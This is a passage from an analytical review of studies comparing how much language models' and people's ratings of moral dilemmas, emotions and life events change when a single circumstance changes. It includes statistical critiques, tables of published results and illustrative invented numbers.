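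| Helping a colleague start their car and missing the start of a concert | ... the start of one's own wedding | 2.90 to 1.20 | 2.96 to 3.84 |

The models' judgements barely change in the first two rows, change too little for the cats and rats, and change slightly too much for the exam notes. For the wedding, the change is in the opposite direction, as people thought less of the helper who missed it but GPT-4o-mini rated them more favourably.

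Over all 30 items, the models moved much less than people:

| Rater | Mean change, ignoring direction | Share of the human change | Correlation between original and reworded ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | 0.54 |
| CENTAUR | 1.25 | 57% | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.18 | 54% | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.75 | 34% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 19% | 0.99 |

The shares count a change in the wrong direction the same as one in the right direction, so they are not quite shift ratios. The published averages for each item make it possible to correct this for GPT-4o-mini, which moved in the opposite direction to people on 6 of the 30 items, though mostly by a tiny amount. With those changes counted as negative, its average shift in the human direction is about 0.31 points, or 14% of people's average shift.

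Every model's ratings of the original items correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher, but the researchers could learn almost nothing from this about how the models would respond to a change. Schröder and colleagues think the models respond more to similarity of text than to similarity of meaning, and that the original items may resemble the models' training data or even be part of it.

If that is right, it is a problem for tests of seriousness ratings. Good paired descriptions differ by only a word or two, such as "two years" and "two weeks", and a model that mostly follows the wording would react too little to such small changes. The problem may be smaller for the description of Maria and her packaging firm, because it doesn't resemble a well-known text and so the model has less of a familiar version to fall back on.

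Many of the reworded items are also bizarre. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone closes the lift door on an elderly mosquito. A model may treat "shave" as a typo and rate the sentence that the writer probably meant. That is often sensible in a chat, but the instructions warned that strange wording was intentional. GPT-4o-mini's largest change fits this explanation, since it came on an item about killing rats, which isn't odd. But misread typos can't be the whole explanation, because the model's rating hardly changed for "rightfully convicted prisoners", which isn't especially odd either.

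Strangeness could have affected people as well. On all 30 items, rewording moved people's average rating towards the middle of the scale or past it, as would happen if some people were puzzled and chose a number near zero. Their ratings would then have changed more than their moral judgements did. A pair about savings or a planned pregnancy would avoid this problem, because both versions describe ordinary lives.

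### Outcome, fairness and blame

A change in one fact may matter only in combination with others. For example, losing a job without savings is worse if the next job is a long way off. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) tested whether models combine facts this way when they judge emotions.

Their stories are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the other. In one version, John and Bill are on a game show with a prize of $10,000. They promise each other to split it, then each secretly chooses "split" or "steal". If only one steals, he takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The other two versions are about a business deal and a couple deciding whether to commit.

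The researchers combined the four possible outcomes with three options for fairness (John thinks the outcome is fair, thinks it is unfair, or the text doesn't say) and four for responsibility (John, Bill, both, or not stated). They wrote each of the 48 combinations in three settings, with three phrasings of each, which gave 432 descriptions. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and OpenAI's o3-mini rated how strongly John would feel each of six emotions, on a scale with only three steps, such as "not angry", "slightly angry" and "very angry".

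Most interactions between outcome and fairness were significant, meaning that the effect of one depended on the other, so the models combined the two to some extent. They tended to rate anger higher when John had split and Bill had stolen. But when the text stated that John found the outcome unfair, some models, Gemma in particular, rated his anger as high whatever had happened.

Who was responsible made little difference to how angry the models rated John. Yeo and Jaidka expected the most anger when Bill had betrayed John and the text made Bill mainly responsible, but they didn't find this. When asked directly who John thought was responsible, the models gave answers that matched the text, so they had apparently processed the information but used it little in rating his anger.

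The researchers also found no significant three-way interaction, in which the effect of blaming Bill would depend on the combination of outcome and fairness. They take this to suggest that the models do not determine the strength of an emotion by integrating outcomes with appraisals. That conclusion is too strong, because the significant interactions between outcome and fairness are themselves a kind of integration, and a non-significant result can simply come from a test that is too weak.

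Each of the 48 combinations has only nine descriptions. Suppose a model's anger ratings within a combination have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between the average ratings of two combinations has a margin of error of about 0.46 points. A simple three-way interaction compares eight combinations, and its margin of error is about 0.92 points. The lowest and highest answers are 2 points apart, so a real interaction of nearly half the length of the scale could still produce an estimate compatible with zero.

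To show that the models change their judgements too little, the researchers would need people's ratings as well as an interval narrow enough to show invariance. The study compared the models with the predictions of appraisal theory and collected no human ratings of the same descriptions. People's answers might well show no significant three-way interaction either, in which case its absence from the models' answers would not be a failure.

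In the rewording study, the correlations between original and reworded ratings for Llama and CENTAUR (0.80 and 0.83) did not differ significantly from people's (0.54) after a correction for multiple tests. With only 30 items, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two models respond as people do. In a more sensitive test from the same study, separate regression lines for people and for each of these models fitted significantly better than a shared one.

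### Whether a narrow scale explains the small shifts

A model that uses less of the scale than people do could report a smaller difference between two situations even if it judges the difference as they do. There is good evidence that models often use less of the scale. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 37 models answered two work questionnaires as simulated employees. For the median model, the standard deviation of the answers to an item was 0.55 times the human one on the first questionnaire and 0.47 times on the second.

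*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) traced part of such a gap to the choice of words on the scale. When a simulated person did not use something at all, the model had that fact but still tended to answer "not really" rather than "not at all", the end of the scale.

A model that uses less of the scale has a lower shift ratio, so it can seem to react too little to the circumstance. This is a serious objection to any study that reports only the size of the shifts.

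It doesn't work for GPT-4o-mini in the rewording study, though. On the original items, people's average rating of the good acts was about 5.7 points above their average for the bad ones. For GPT-4o-mini the gap was about 7.5 points, so the model spread good and bad further apart than people did while changing its ratings by a fifth as much. Of its 60 average ratings, 54 were at least 3 points from zero, compared with 16 of people's. (People's averages are less extreme partly because people disagree with one another.)

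Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar pattern after comparing text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o with 940 people. The models rated bad acts as worse and good acts as better than people did, and they used few of the available ratings, though these evidently included extreme ones.

The scale left the model almost 8 points of room to rate shaving the elder higher than shaming him. The bottom of the scale could still hide a difference if the model's "true" rating were far below −4 for shaming him and slightly below −4 for shaving him, since both would come out near −4. But the model would then have to regard giving a man a shave as about as unethical as anything the scale can express, which would be a worse error than under-reaction.

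### Newer and larger models

The models in these studies are old or small by the standards of October 2026, so current models may not have this problem. But in the rewording study, GPT-4o-mini changed its ratings the least, even though it is newer than GPT-3.5-Turbo and came highest of the four models in a public ranking of chatbots.

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers induced emotions in seven models before asking for moral ratings, and the smaller models' ratings moved more than the larger ones'. An induced emotion is arguably a bad reason to change a moral judgement, so the larger models may have been right to change theirs less.

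The best evidence on current models is *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), whose latest version tests GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, among others. The researchers wrote 270 everyday scenarios, each meant to evoke one of 15 emotions and naming that emotion in the text. They asked eight models and 72 Americans to imagine themselves in the scenarios and answer 17 questions about each, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it required, on a scale from 1 to 11.

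All eight models varied their answers less than people did across scenarios for the same emotion, and more across scenarios for different emotions. The two newest commercial models showed this pattern most strongly. A program could also identify the emotion far better from a model's ratings (a score of 0.63 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect) than from people's (0.26).

A model might rate all job losses about the same and all bereavements about the same, with a wide gap between the two. That gap would make it seem to use the scale well, but its ratings would miss most of the difference that circumstances make within each kind of event.

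People's averages rest on only about four ratings per question and scenario, so they are noisy. This noise makes people's answers to similar scenarios look more varied than they are, which can make the models seem to under-react when they don't. The researchers report that their results hold after controlling for it. The study also can't show how far a model's ratings move when a single circumstance changes, because the scenarios for each emotion differ in many ways at once.

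Naming the emotion might have encouraged stereotyped answers. When the researchers removed the name from the models' prompts, the pattern weakened but remained significant for every model, even though people had seen the name.

It is unclear whether training is making the problem better or worse. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a large study in which training language models to be assistants made them worse at imitating people, and more so with each generation. But *Too Categorical to be Human* followed Olmo models through training and found that their answers for any one emotion were already too uniform before the assistant training, which made little difference.

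### A test that could settle it

To separate a narrow scale from under-reaction, a researcher can add reference events that have nothing to do with the circumstance under test. People and models would rate a missed bus and the death of a child on the same scale as the two job losses. All the numbers here are invented:

| Rater | Missed bus | Death of a child | Gap | Job loss, with then without savings | Shift | Shift ÷ gap |
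|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 95 | 90 | 50 to 77 | 27 | 0.30 |
| Model A | 35 | 75 | 40 | 52 to 64 | 12 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 5 | 95 | 90 | 60 to 72 | 12 | 0.13 |

Models A and B both have a shift ratio of 0.44, but for different reasons. Model A's ratings all fall within a narrow range, and relative to that range they change with the savings as much as people's ratings do. Model B's ratings span the whole scale but change too little with the savings.

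Two reference events are enough only if the model compresses the scale evenly, and the researcher can't safely assume that, because GPT-4o-mini mostly avoided the middle. With a dozen events ranging from trivial to terrible, the researcher could work out which human rating corresponds to each of the model's ratings, convert the model's two ratings for job loss, and compare the resulting shift with the human one. If the model gives several events the same rating, no conversion can separate them, and the researcher would need a forced choice, as with Ruth's two losses.

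A study should give the same descriptions, with identical prompts, to an older and a newer model from the same company, and to a small and a large one. Otherwise, differences in the test could explain differences between the models. Trying several question formats would also help, because GPT-4's answers depended heavily on the format in 2023.

The small shifts would still matter to anyone who uses the raw numbers, even if a narrow scale explained most of them. If a support service called back everyone whose situation scored 70 or more, Maria would get a call when she has no savings if the service used people's ratings, but not if it used Model A's rating of 64.

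## Where models change their judgements too much

When researchers rerun published experiments with models in place of people, the models' average answers often differ more between conditions than the people's did. These experiments cover topics such as management, news and climate policy, and none is known to have included ratings of how serious a life event was.

### 156 experiments with models as participants

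Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 to rerun 156 experiments from 50 articles, ten from each of five management and psychology journals. *Nature Computational Science* published the study in August 2025 (Tsinghua SEM, 2025). In the original experiments, people read a description of a situation and answered questions about it, much as in a test with paired descriptions. Each simulated participant saw only one version of the description, and each condition had as many simulated participants as the original had people.

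Cui and colleagues counted a significant effect found in humans as reproduced if the model's answers also showed a significant effect in the same direction. They reported main effects (the average effect of one factor) separately from interactions.

| Model | Main effects reproduced | Interactions reproduced | Significant main effects where people had shown none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% | 46% | 68% |
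| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 62% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76% | 63% | 83% |

The last column is weaker evidence of overcorrection than it seems, because whether a shift is significant depends on how much individual answers vary as well as on the size of the shift. On average, the standard deviation of GPT-4's answers was 45% smaller than that of people's. Suppose the standard deviation is 25 points for people and 14 for GPT-4. With 50 answers per condition, a shift has to reach about 10 points to be significant for people, but only about 5.5 for GPT-4. If both shift by 7 points, only GPT-4's shift is significant, even though it is the same size as people's.

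Counting each answer from a model as a separate participant adds to this problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists this as a statistical error, because many outputs from one model under similar prompts are not independent. A researcher can also make almost any difference statistically significant by running the model more times.

GPT-4 also reproduced 42% of the main effects involving race, compared with 77% of those that didn't, and 58% of the main effects involving gender, compared with 74% of those that didn't. Cui and colleagues suggest that training models in certain values makes them cautious about such subjects. If a description of a pregnant woman prompts similar caution, a model could overreact to savings and still react too little to whether she wants the pregnancy.

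### Larger in points or only relative to the spread

The models' effects were also larger than people's. Cui and colleagues converted each effect to Fisher's z, a transformed correlation. The average z was 0.27 for people, 0.52 for GPT-4, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.86 for Claude. These effects are standardised, so the smaller spread of the models' answers could explain some or all of the gap.

To check this, Cui and colleagues compared the differences between condition means directly. On average, these differences were larger than people's by 147% for GPT-4, 234% for DeepSeek and 271% for Claude. They conclude that the larger effects come mainly from these larger differences, and only partly from the smaller spread.

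However, these percentages don't fit the average effects very well. For two equal groups, a z-value corresponds to a difference of 2 × sinh(z) standard deviations, which gives 0.54 for people and 1.08 for GPT-4, about twice as much. GPT-4's standard deviation is only 0.55 times the human one, so its difference in points should be about 1.1 times people's (2 × 0.55), far below the reported average of 2.5 times. The table repeats this calculation for the other models, with people's value as 1 in every column.

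| Model | Standardised effect | Standard deviation | Difference in points, calculated | Difference in points, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.0 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 | 0.48 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

The calculated figures are rough because they combine averages over many different studies. They may also be too low. GPT-4's answers moved in the opposite direction to people's for about a fifth of the main effects, and these reversals count as negative in the correlations, which lowers the average. The reported figures are probably too high for a typical study, because a percentage becomes very large when the human difference is very small. For example, if people's ratings shift by 0.1 points and a model's by 1 point, the increase is 900%.

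So the models' effects appear to be larger than the human effects in points as well as after standardisation, but the excess in points is uncertain, especially for GPT-4. The models may exceed the true human effects by more than they exceed the published ones, because journals are more likely to publish significant results, and published effects therefore tend to be larger than the true ones.

The three models are also old. Cui and colleagues developed their prompts with GPT-4 and reused them unchanged for the other two, so the differences between the models could be partly due to the prompts.

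### Three models and a credibility label

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, and two small open ones. They used data from 522 Americans who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of these participants, 244 also saw an AI system's verdict on each headline, ranging from "inaccurate" to "accurate". The models received the same headlines and verdicts, and a short description of each participant, including their politics.

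All three models reproduced the direction of the label's average effect, but not always its size. The table shows the share of the variance in ratings explained by the presence of a label (partial eta squared), and the gap in points between headlines that favoured the participant's own political side and those that favoured the other side.

| Rater | Share of variance due to the label | Gap between own side and other side |
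|---|---|---|
| People | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.168 | about 0 |

GPT-5.2 came close to people on both measures, so a model can avoid overcorrecting. Llama reacted far too strongly to the label but not at all to whether a headline suited the participant's politics, so any single verdict on whether it is "too sensitive" would be wrong about one of these results. A model rating job loss could similarly overreact to the person's savings but ignore how long the search for work would take.

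Measured in standard deviations, Llama's ratings shift about eight times as much as human ratings. Its share of variance is 56 times the human share, but that figure exaggerates the difference because a share of variance grows roughly with the square of the shift. Part of the eightfold difference could still come from a narrow spread in Llama's ratings, since the researchers switched off the model's randomness.

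People may have responded to the labels even though their average change was small, because a label of "accurate" should raise a rating and a label of "inaccurate" should lower it, and these changes partly cancel in the average. Hoq and Weninger therefore also compared the changes for 63 combinations of headline, political group and label. The models' changes correlated with people's at 0.86 for GPT-5.2, 0.85 for Gemma and 0.72 for Llama. Gemma's changes were smaller than people's despite the high correlation.

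### Realistic answers and wrong effects

The climate study *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* also reports the size of both kinds of error. It used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries, whom researchers had randomly assigned to one of 11 climate messages and exercises or to none. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted each person's answers from a profile.

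| Predictor | Average error for a person's answer | Average error for an intervention's effect |
|---|---|---|
| The three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two simple regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The models were nearly as accurate as the regressions on individual answers, but their errors on the effects were about twice as large. The regressions had an advantage because they learned from some of the human answers in every condition. All of these errors are in points on a 0–100 scale, so a difference in spread can't explain them.

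A model's error in predicting an effect is easy to miss because people's individual answers are so hard to predict. Suppose a message raises people's support for a policy by 1 point, but a model predicts a rise of 10. This error adds 9 points to its prediction for everyone who read the message. If its predictions were already off by 25 points on average, in both directions, the extra error would raise that average only to about 26 points (assuming normally distributed errors). Someone checking the individual answers would hardly notice that the predicted effect was ten times too large.

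GPT-4o-mini tended to predict too large a change in beliefs and policy support, but too small a change in behaviour for at least one exercise, in which people wrote a letter as their future selves. It also linked beliefs to behaviour too closely. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking part in a task to fund tree planting was 0.11 in people and 0.39 in the model's predictions.

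Links this tight could make models change their ratings of life events too much. If a model treats all the harms of a job loss as closely connected, having savings might lower its estimate of the harm from lost status and routine as well as from money worries. But this is speculative, and tight links don't necessarily make the effects less accurate. A prompt that told the models to reason from a theory of how values lead to action raised GPT-4o-mini's correlation to 0.75, but it also gave the most accurate effects for all three models.

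### Sharper categories

A model could also overcorrect if it sorts situations into sharper categories than people do, as the models in *Too Categorical to be Human* did with emotions. The researchers treated each scenario as a point in a space with 17 dimensions, one for each appraisal question. The guilt scenarios, for example, form one cloud of points, and the anger scenarios form another.

The researchers measured the distance between two clouds as how far the points of one would have to move to match the other (the Wasserstein distance). They also split each emotion's scenarios into random halves and measured the distance between the halves, which shows how much the answers vary within a single emotion.

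To tell two emotions apart, a classifier relied on the equivalent of 3 to 4 of the 17 questions for models and about 9 for people. Different models also agreed with one another about each emotion more than groups of people did. The models' categories became even more distinct when the task was reworded to ask about someone else's experience instead of their own. This matters here because descriptions of people like Maria and Joanne are also in the third person.

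The researchers also tested six versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, saved at different stages of training. After pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of writing, its answers within each emotion were already uniform, but different emotions were even less distinct than in people's answers. The distance between emotions changed most during mid-training, a later stage that used a lot of text involving reasoning.

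The assistant training that followed hardly changed either feature, but it made Olmo concentrate its probability on fewer ratings. That could make a standardised effect larger even if the shift in points stayed the same. These results come from one small model family, so other models may have acquired sharp categories at a different stage or for a different reason.

If models also treat "unwanted pregnancy" as a sharp category, the word "unwanted" could make them overcorrect and rate Joanne's pregnancy like a typical unwanted one, despite her secure job and good relationship. This is an inference, since the study tested emotions and not life events.

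Suppose that people rate the pregnancy 20 when Joanne wants it, 45 when she doesn't but her life is secure, and 75 when she doesn't and her life is insecure. A model with sharp categories might give 15, 68 and 75. The same sharp category would make it overcorrect when the pregnancy becomes unwanted (a shift of 53 points instead of 25) and under-react when her life becomes insecure (7 points instead of 30).

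However, GPT-4o-mini hardly reacted to the loaded word "rightfully" in Schröder and colleagues' rewording study, which is evidence against this idea. A researcher could test the idea by comparing the label "unwanted" with the plain statement that Joanne had decided against having a second child. If the label added, for example, 30 points to the model's shift but only 5 to people's, the sharp category would be a likely cause.

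### Guessing the purpose of the test

A description of Maria only a few sentences long would be unlikely to mention her savings unless they mattered. A model might infer that the researcher is testing whether savings change the rating, and give the answer the researcher seems to expect. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics, a term from Martin Orne's 1962 work.

People can pick up the same hints, so this leads to overcorrection only if models respond to them more than people do. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the effects. It also cites a framework in which people must be aware of the hypothesis, want to comply with it and have a strategy for doing so. A model trained to be helpful could meet all three conditions, but that is a guess.

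The best evidence for this explanation is that models can give too much weight to whatever a prompt mentions. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) simulated shoppers deciding whether to buy 40 grocery products at various prices. They argue that stating a competing product's price makes that price artificially prominent in the model's decision, whereas real shoppers often don't think about it. However, a model could overweight a stated fact without inferring what the experimenter is testing.

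Some of Gui and Toubia's other results are evidence against the idea that models err mainly because they guess an experiment's purpose. When Gui and Toubia told the models how the experiment was designed, the simulated purchases became more accurate for every model tested. If the errors came mostly from models inferring the design and answering to please the researcher, describing the design to them should have made the purchases less accurate. However, telling a model that a price varies does not reveal which result the researcher hopes for.

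Cui and colleagues' replication also gives little support to the idea. They had to adapt the prompt in 35% of the studies, for instance because GPT-4 had ignored an important part of the description, which one would not expect of a model that readily spots the purpose of a test. Making those details more conspicuous could also have given the purpose away, but GPT-4 did not exaggerate the human effects significantly more in the adapted studies than in the rest. If GPT-4 remembered the published findings, one might also expect it to do better on studies published before 2022 than on later ones, but the difference was not significant (it replicated 75% of main effects against 68%).

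### Changes that the researcher didn't make

Gui and Toubia found another cause of error. When they raised a product's price, GPT-4o-mini also assumed that the shopper had paid more for it last time, that competing products cost more and that the product would keep for longer. These things often go together in real shops, but the experiment was supposed to change only the price. Simulated demand was lower at very low prices than at moderate ones, while real people bought less as the price rose.

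*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem user drift when it affects the simulated person. Two simulated people who start with the same short description can become different people because of what happens in the experiment. For example, a model that plays a 30-year-old man might turn him into a serious athlete when a health coach uses technical language, and into a less active man when the coach speaks more generally. The resulting difference in his answers can be larger or smaller than the true effect of the coach's language.

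Lin and colleagues tested for drift by asking about traits that the experiment could not have changed, such as the simulated person's race. They found that these traits changed between conditions in several families of models. Adding relevant facts to the description reduced the drift, while adding less relevant facts had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased it.

When Maria's money will last only two weeks, a model rating her job loss may assume that she also has debts or poor health. As with the guesses about Joanne, this distorts the comparison only if people make different assumptions.

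A researcher could therefore ask people and the model, after the rating, how healthy Maria was before she lost her job and whether she had any debts. If the model's answers differ more between the two descriptions than people's do, stating these facts in both descriptions should bring the gap between the model's two ratings closer to the gap between people's. To test whether guesses about the study's purpose affect the ratings, the researcher could tell some people, and the model in some runs, that savings probably won't affect the rating, and say in the other cases that savings probably will. If this changes the model's gap much more than people's, the researcher's expectations are influencing the model's ratings.

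## Whether models respond to the same circumstances as people

Models can match people's ratings of single descriptions very closely. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, gave five models words and pictures that large groups of people had already rated for emotional content. Each model rated every item in 20 separate runs. For words, GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93 for five basic emotions such as fear and sadness, 0.90 for how pleasant a word is, and 0.79 for how arousing it is. The researchers left out any item that set off a model's content filter, which may have removed some of the most disturbing ones.

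*Use of a Large Language Model to Reveal Narrative Architectures* (Bonanno, 2026) used texts closer to descriptions of life events. In interviews, 106 American veterans spent a few minutes describing their move from military to civilian life. Ten experts rated the stress in 20 of these accounts from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings correlated at 0.955 with the experts' averages (95% interval 0.89 to 0.98) and differed from them by half a point on average. Across all 106 accounts, the model's ratings correlated at 0.70 with the veterans' own ratings of how difficult the move had been.

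Neither study shows whether a model's ratings change with circumstances as people's do. One study used single words, which describe no circumstances. The veterans' accounts in the other describe many, but each account has only one version, so we can't compare the ratings of the same veteran with and without work. The veterans also said how they felt. One who received a 5 from the model began by calling the experience "pretty horrible", so the model did not have to infer from the circumstances that it was bad.

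A model's ratings can also correlate highly with people's across different events even if they don't change with circumstances at all. Suppose that people's ratings of a set of events have a standard deviation of 20 points and that the model's ratings match them exactly. If half of the descriptions then add a circumstance that raises people's ratings by 20 points but doesn't change the model's, the two sets of ratings would still correlate at 0.89. If the circumstance raised people's ratings by only 10 points, the correlation would be 0.97.

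### Dilemmas with one thing added

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, directly compared shifts in models' and people's moral choices, rather than in their gravity ratings. They started with 302 short dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill the gang's leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three variants of each dilemma, and the researchers checked them by hand.

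| Added context | Number of variants | Change to the hostage dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 269 | Killing the leader could also prevent further crimes |
| Emotion | 138 | The hostages scream and plead on a recording |
| Relationship | 178 | The hostages are your family |

The 22 models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each answered every version 60 times, in three question formats and with the two actions in both orders. The contextual preference shift is the share of answers that break the rule with the added context, minus the share that break it without that context. If a model chooses to kill the leader in 30% of answers when the hostages are strangers and 42% when they are family, the shift is 0.12. A shift in ratings is calculated the same way, with ratings in place of probabilities.

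Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 0.05 to 0.15. Consequences had the largest average effect, followed by emotion and then relationship. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than older ones, while newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek shifted more.

Some of these differences may come from the length of the text. On average, the relationship variants are only about 1.5 words longer than the original dilemmas, while the consequence variants are 10 words longer and the emotion variants more than 12. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they included no variants with irrelevant changes, so it isn't possible to tell from the study how much of the shift any added sentence would have caused.

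People may also change what they would do without changing how serious they think the event is. The kidnapping is equally serious for the hostages whether or not they are related to the person deciding, but people may feel more obliged to save their own family. Conversely, someone could find the situation far worse after hearing the screams and still refuse to kill.

### People shift for different reasons

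Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people, mostly young Europeans, on 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of each dilemma and had to follow their first intuition. The table compares their average shifts with the models' average shifts on 108 dilemmas.

| Who answered | Consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.083 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| 15 open models | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
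| 7 closed models | 0.091 | 0.077 | 0.063 |

People shifted most when the dilemma involved someone close to them and least when it spelled out the consequences, which is the reverse of the models' order. But the 95% intervals for people overlap (0.04 to 0.13 for consequences, 0.04 to 0.18 for emotion and 0.05 to 0.19 for relationship), so the true human shifts could be equal or even follow the models' order.

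Sauter and Schirmer suggest that people respond to emotion and relationships by intuition but have to deliberate to weigh consequences. Their instructions told people not to deliberate, which could have produced this result. Or people may already have thought of most of the added consequences. Most readers will realise without being told that killing a gang leader might prevent further crimes, but they can't guess that the hostages are their family.

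The average shifts don't show whether a model reacts to the same dilemmas as people. For this, Sauter and Schirmer ranked the 20 dilemmas by the size of the human shift and by the size of each model's shift, and correlated the two rankings. They also measured agreement on the original dilemmas by sorting the answers into three groups (mostly breaking the rule, mostly keeping it, and ambiguous) and counting how often the model and people fell into the same group. These are the results for five of the models:

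| Model | Agreement on original dilemmas | Correlation of shifts: consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Across the 22 models, the correlations averaged 0.20 for consequences, 0.13 for emotion and 0.18 for relationship. OpenHermes, a small open model, had the highest correlation for emotion, although it disagreed with people on most of the original dilemmas. GPT-5.1, one of the newest models, had correlations near zero.

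The human data are too noisy for these correlations to be much higher. Only about 33 people read each version, so the human shift for a typical dilemma has a margin of error of about 0.2, roughly twice the average shift. The published effect sizes imply that the standard deviation of the human shifts across dilemmas was about 0.11 for consequences, 0.15 for emotion and 0.16 for relationship. With so few readers, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.1.

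So noise could account for nearly all of the variance between dilemmas for consequences, and nearly half for emotion and relationship. By this rough estimate, even a model with exactly the right shifts would correlate with the survey at only about 0.7 for emotion and relationship. With 200 readers per version, the correlation would be about 0.9.

The correlations are also uncertain because they are based on only 20 dilemmas. With that many, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the ranking of the models in the table could easily change with another set of dilemmas.

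In Sauter and Schirmer's published results, models that agreed more with people on the original dilemmas also tended to agree more on the shifts. The correlations across the 22 models were about 0.42 for consequences, 0.47 for emotion and 0.34 for relationship, and noise in both measures probably makes the link look weaker than it is. Sauter and Schirmer's description of the two kinds of agreement as "largely detached" is therefore a little too strong. Still, OpenHermes and GPT-5.1 show that a model's answers to the original dilemmas are an unreliable guide to its shifts.

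In individual dilemmas, models and people sometimes responded differently to the same details. One dilemma was whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the text mentioned the harm that a ban would prevent, people's choices shifted moderately, but some models went from never banning the user to always doing so. Mentioning "sleepless nights and anxiety" had the same effect on some GPT-4 and Claude models. In dilemmas about assisted death, vivid descriptions of agony shifted people's choices but hardly affected most models. An explicit order, such as a military command to stand down while civilians were in danger, also shifted people's choices a lot but hardly affected the models.

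Sauter and Schirmer attribute the lack of change in the ratings to safety training and training in following instructions. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

In other dilemmas, added context shifted the models' answers more than people's because the models started out more cautious. When nearly all people already favour breaking the rule, added context can't raise their share much further.

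### Changing the shift from inside the model

Sauter and Schirmer then tried to control how much one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, shifts. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model is answering. The researchers did this in four steps:

1. They recorded one layer's activations for a dilemma with and without the added context, and subtracted one list from the other.
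2. They averaged these differences over 106 dilemmas, giving more weight to those in which the context had made the model more willing to break the rule. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations.
3. While the model answered new dilemmas, they added a multiple of this direction to its activations, with a strength between −5 and 5.
4. They rescaled the steered activations to their original overall size.

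On 32 new dilemmas, each unit of steering strength raised the average shift by 0.022 for consequences, 0.026 for emotion and 0.017 for relationship. The fitted shift for consequences fell from 0.09 without steering to about −0.02 at a strength of −5, so the context no longer made the model more willing to break the rule. Steering lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability by one to three percentage points.

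Steering may not correct a model that reacts too little or too much, because the researchers steered only the version with the added context. When they steered the original version instead, the model's willingness to break the rule rose by 0.025, 0.028 and 0.020 per unit, slightly more than with the context. Steering both versions would therefore probably leave the gap between them almost unchanged. The direction seems to make the model more willing to break rules with or without the context. Someone running a chatbot would have to steer all of its answers, because they couldn't know which users had described the graver version of an event.

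### Real events and how people appraised them

In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) studied real events instead of invented dilemmas. A chatbot asked 1,000 people in Britain and the United States about a recent event that had affected them emotionally. GPT-4o assembled each person's answers into an account, which the person could correct. The accounts averaged 95 words.

Each person then wrote about five appraisals of the event: how much it mattered (relevance), whether it went as expected (certainty), how it helped or hurt them (congruence), whether they felt in control (control), and who or what was responsible (accountability). They also rated 22 more specific statements from 1 to 5, such as "This situation is under my control", and reported which positive and negative emotions they had felt and how strongly. For 500 of the accounts, five observers read the account and answered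 the same questions as they thought its writer would.

Six models did this too. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were recent commercial models, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B were small general models. PsyLLM had extra training on counselling conversations, and EmoLLaMa on texts about emotion.

The table shows how far the ratings from observers and the two commercial models were from the experiencers' own. Each number is the average of the published errors for the statements about that appraisal, and 0 means a perfect match.

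| Appraisal | Observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
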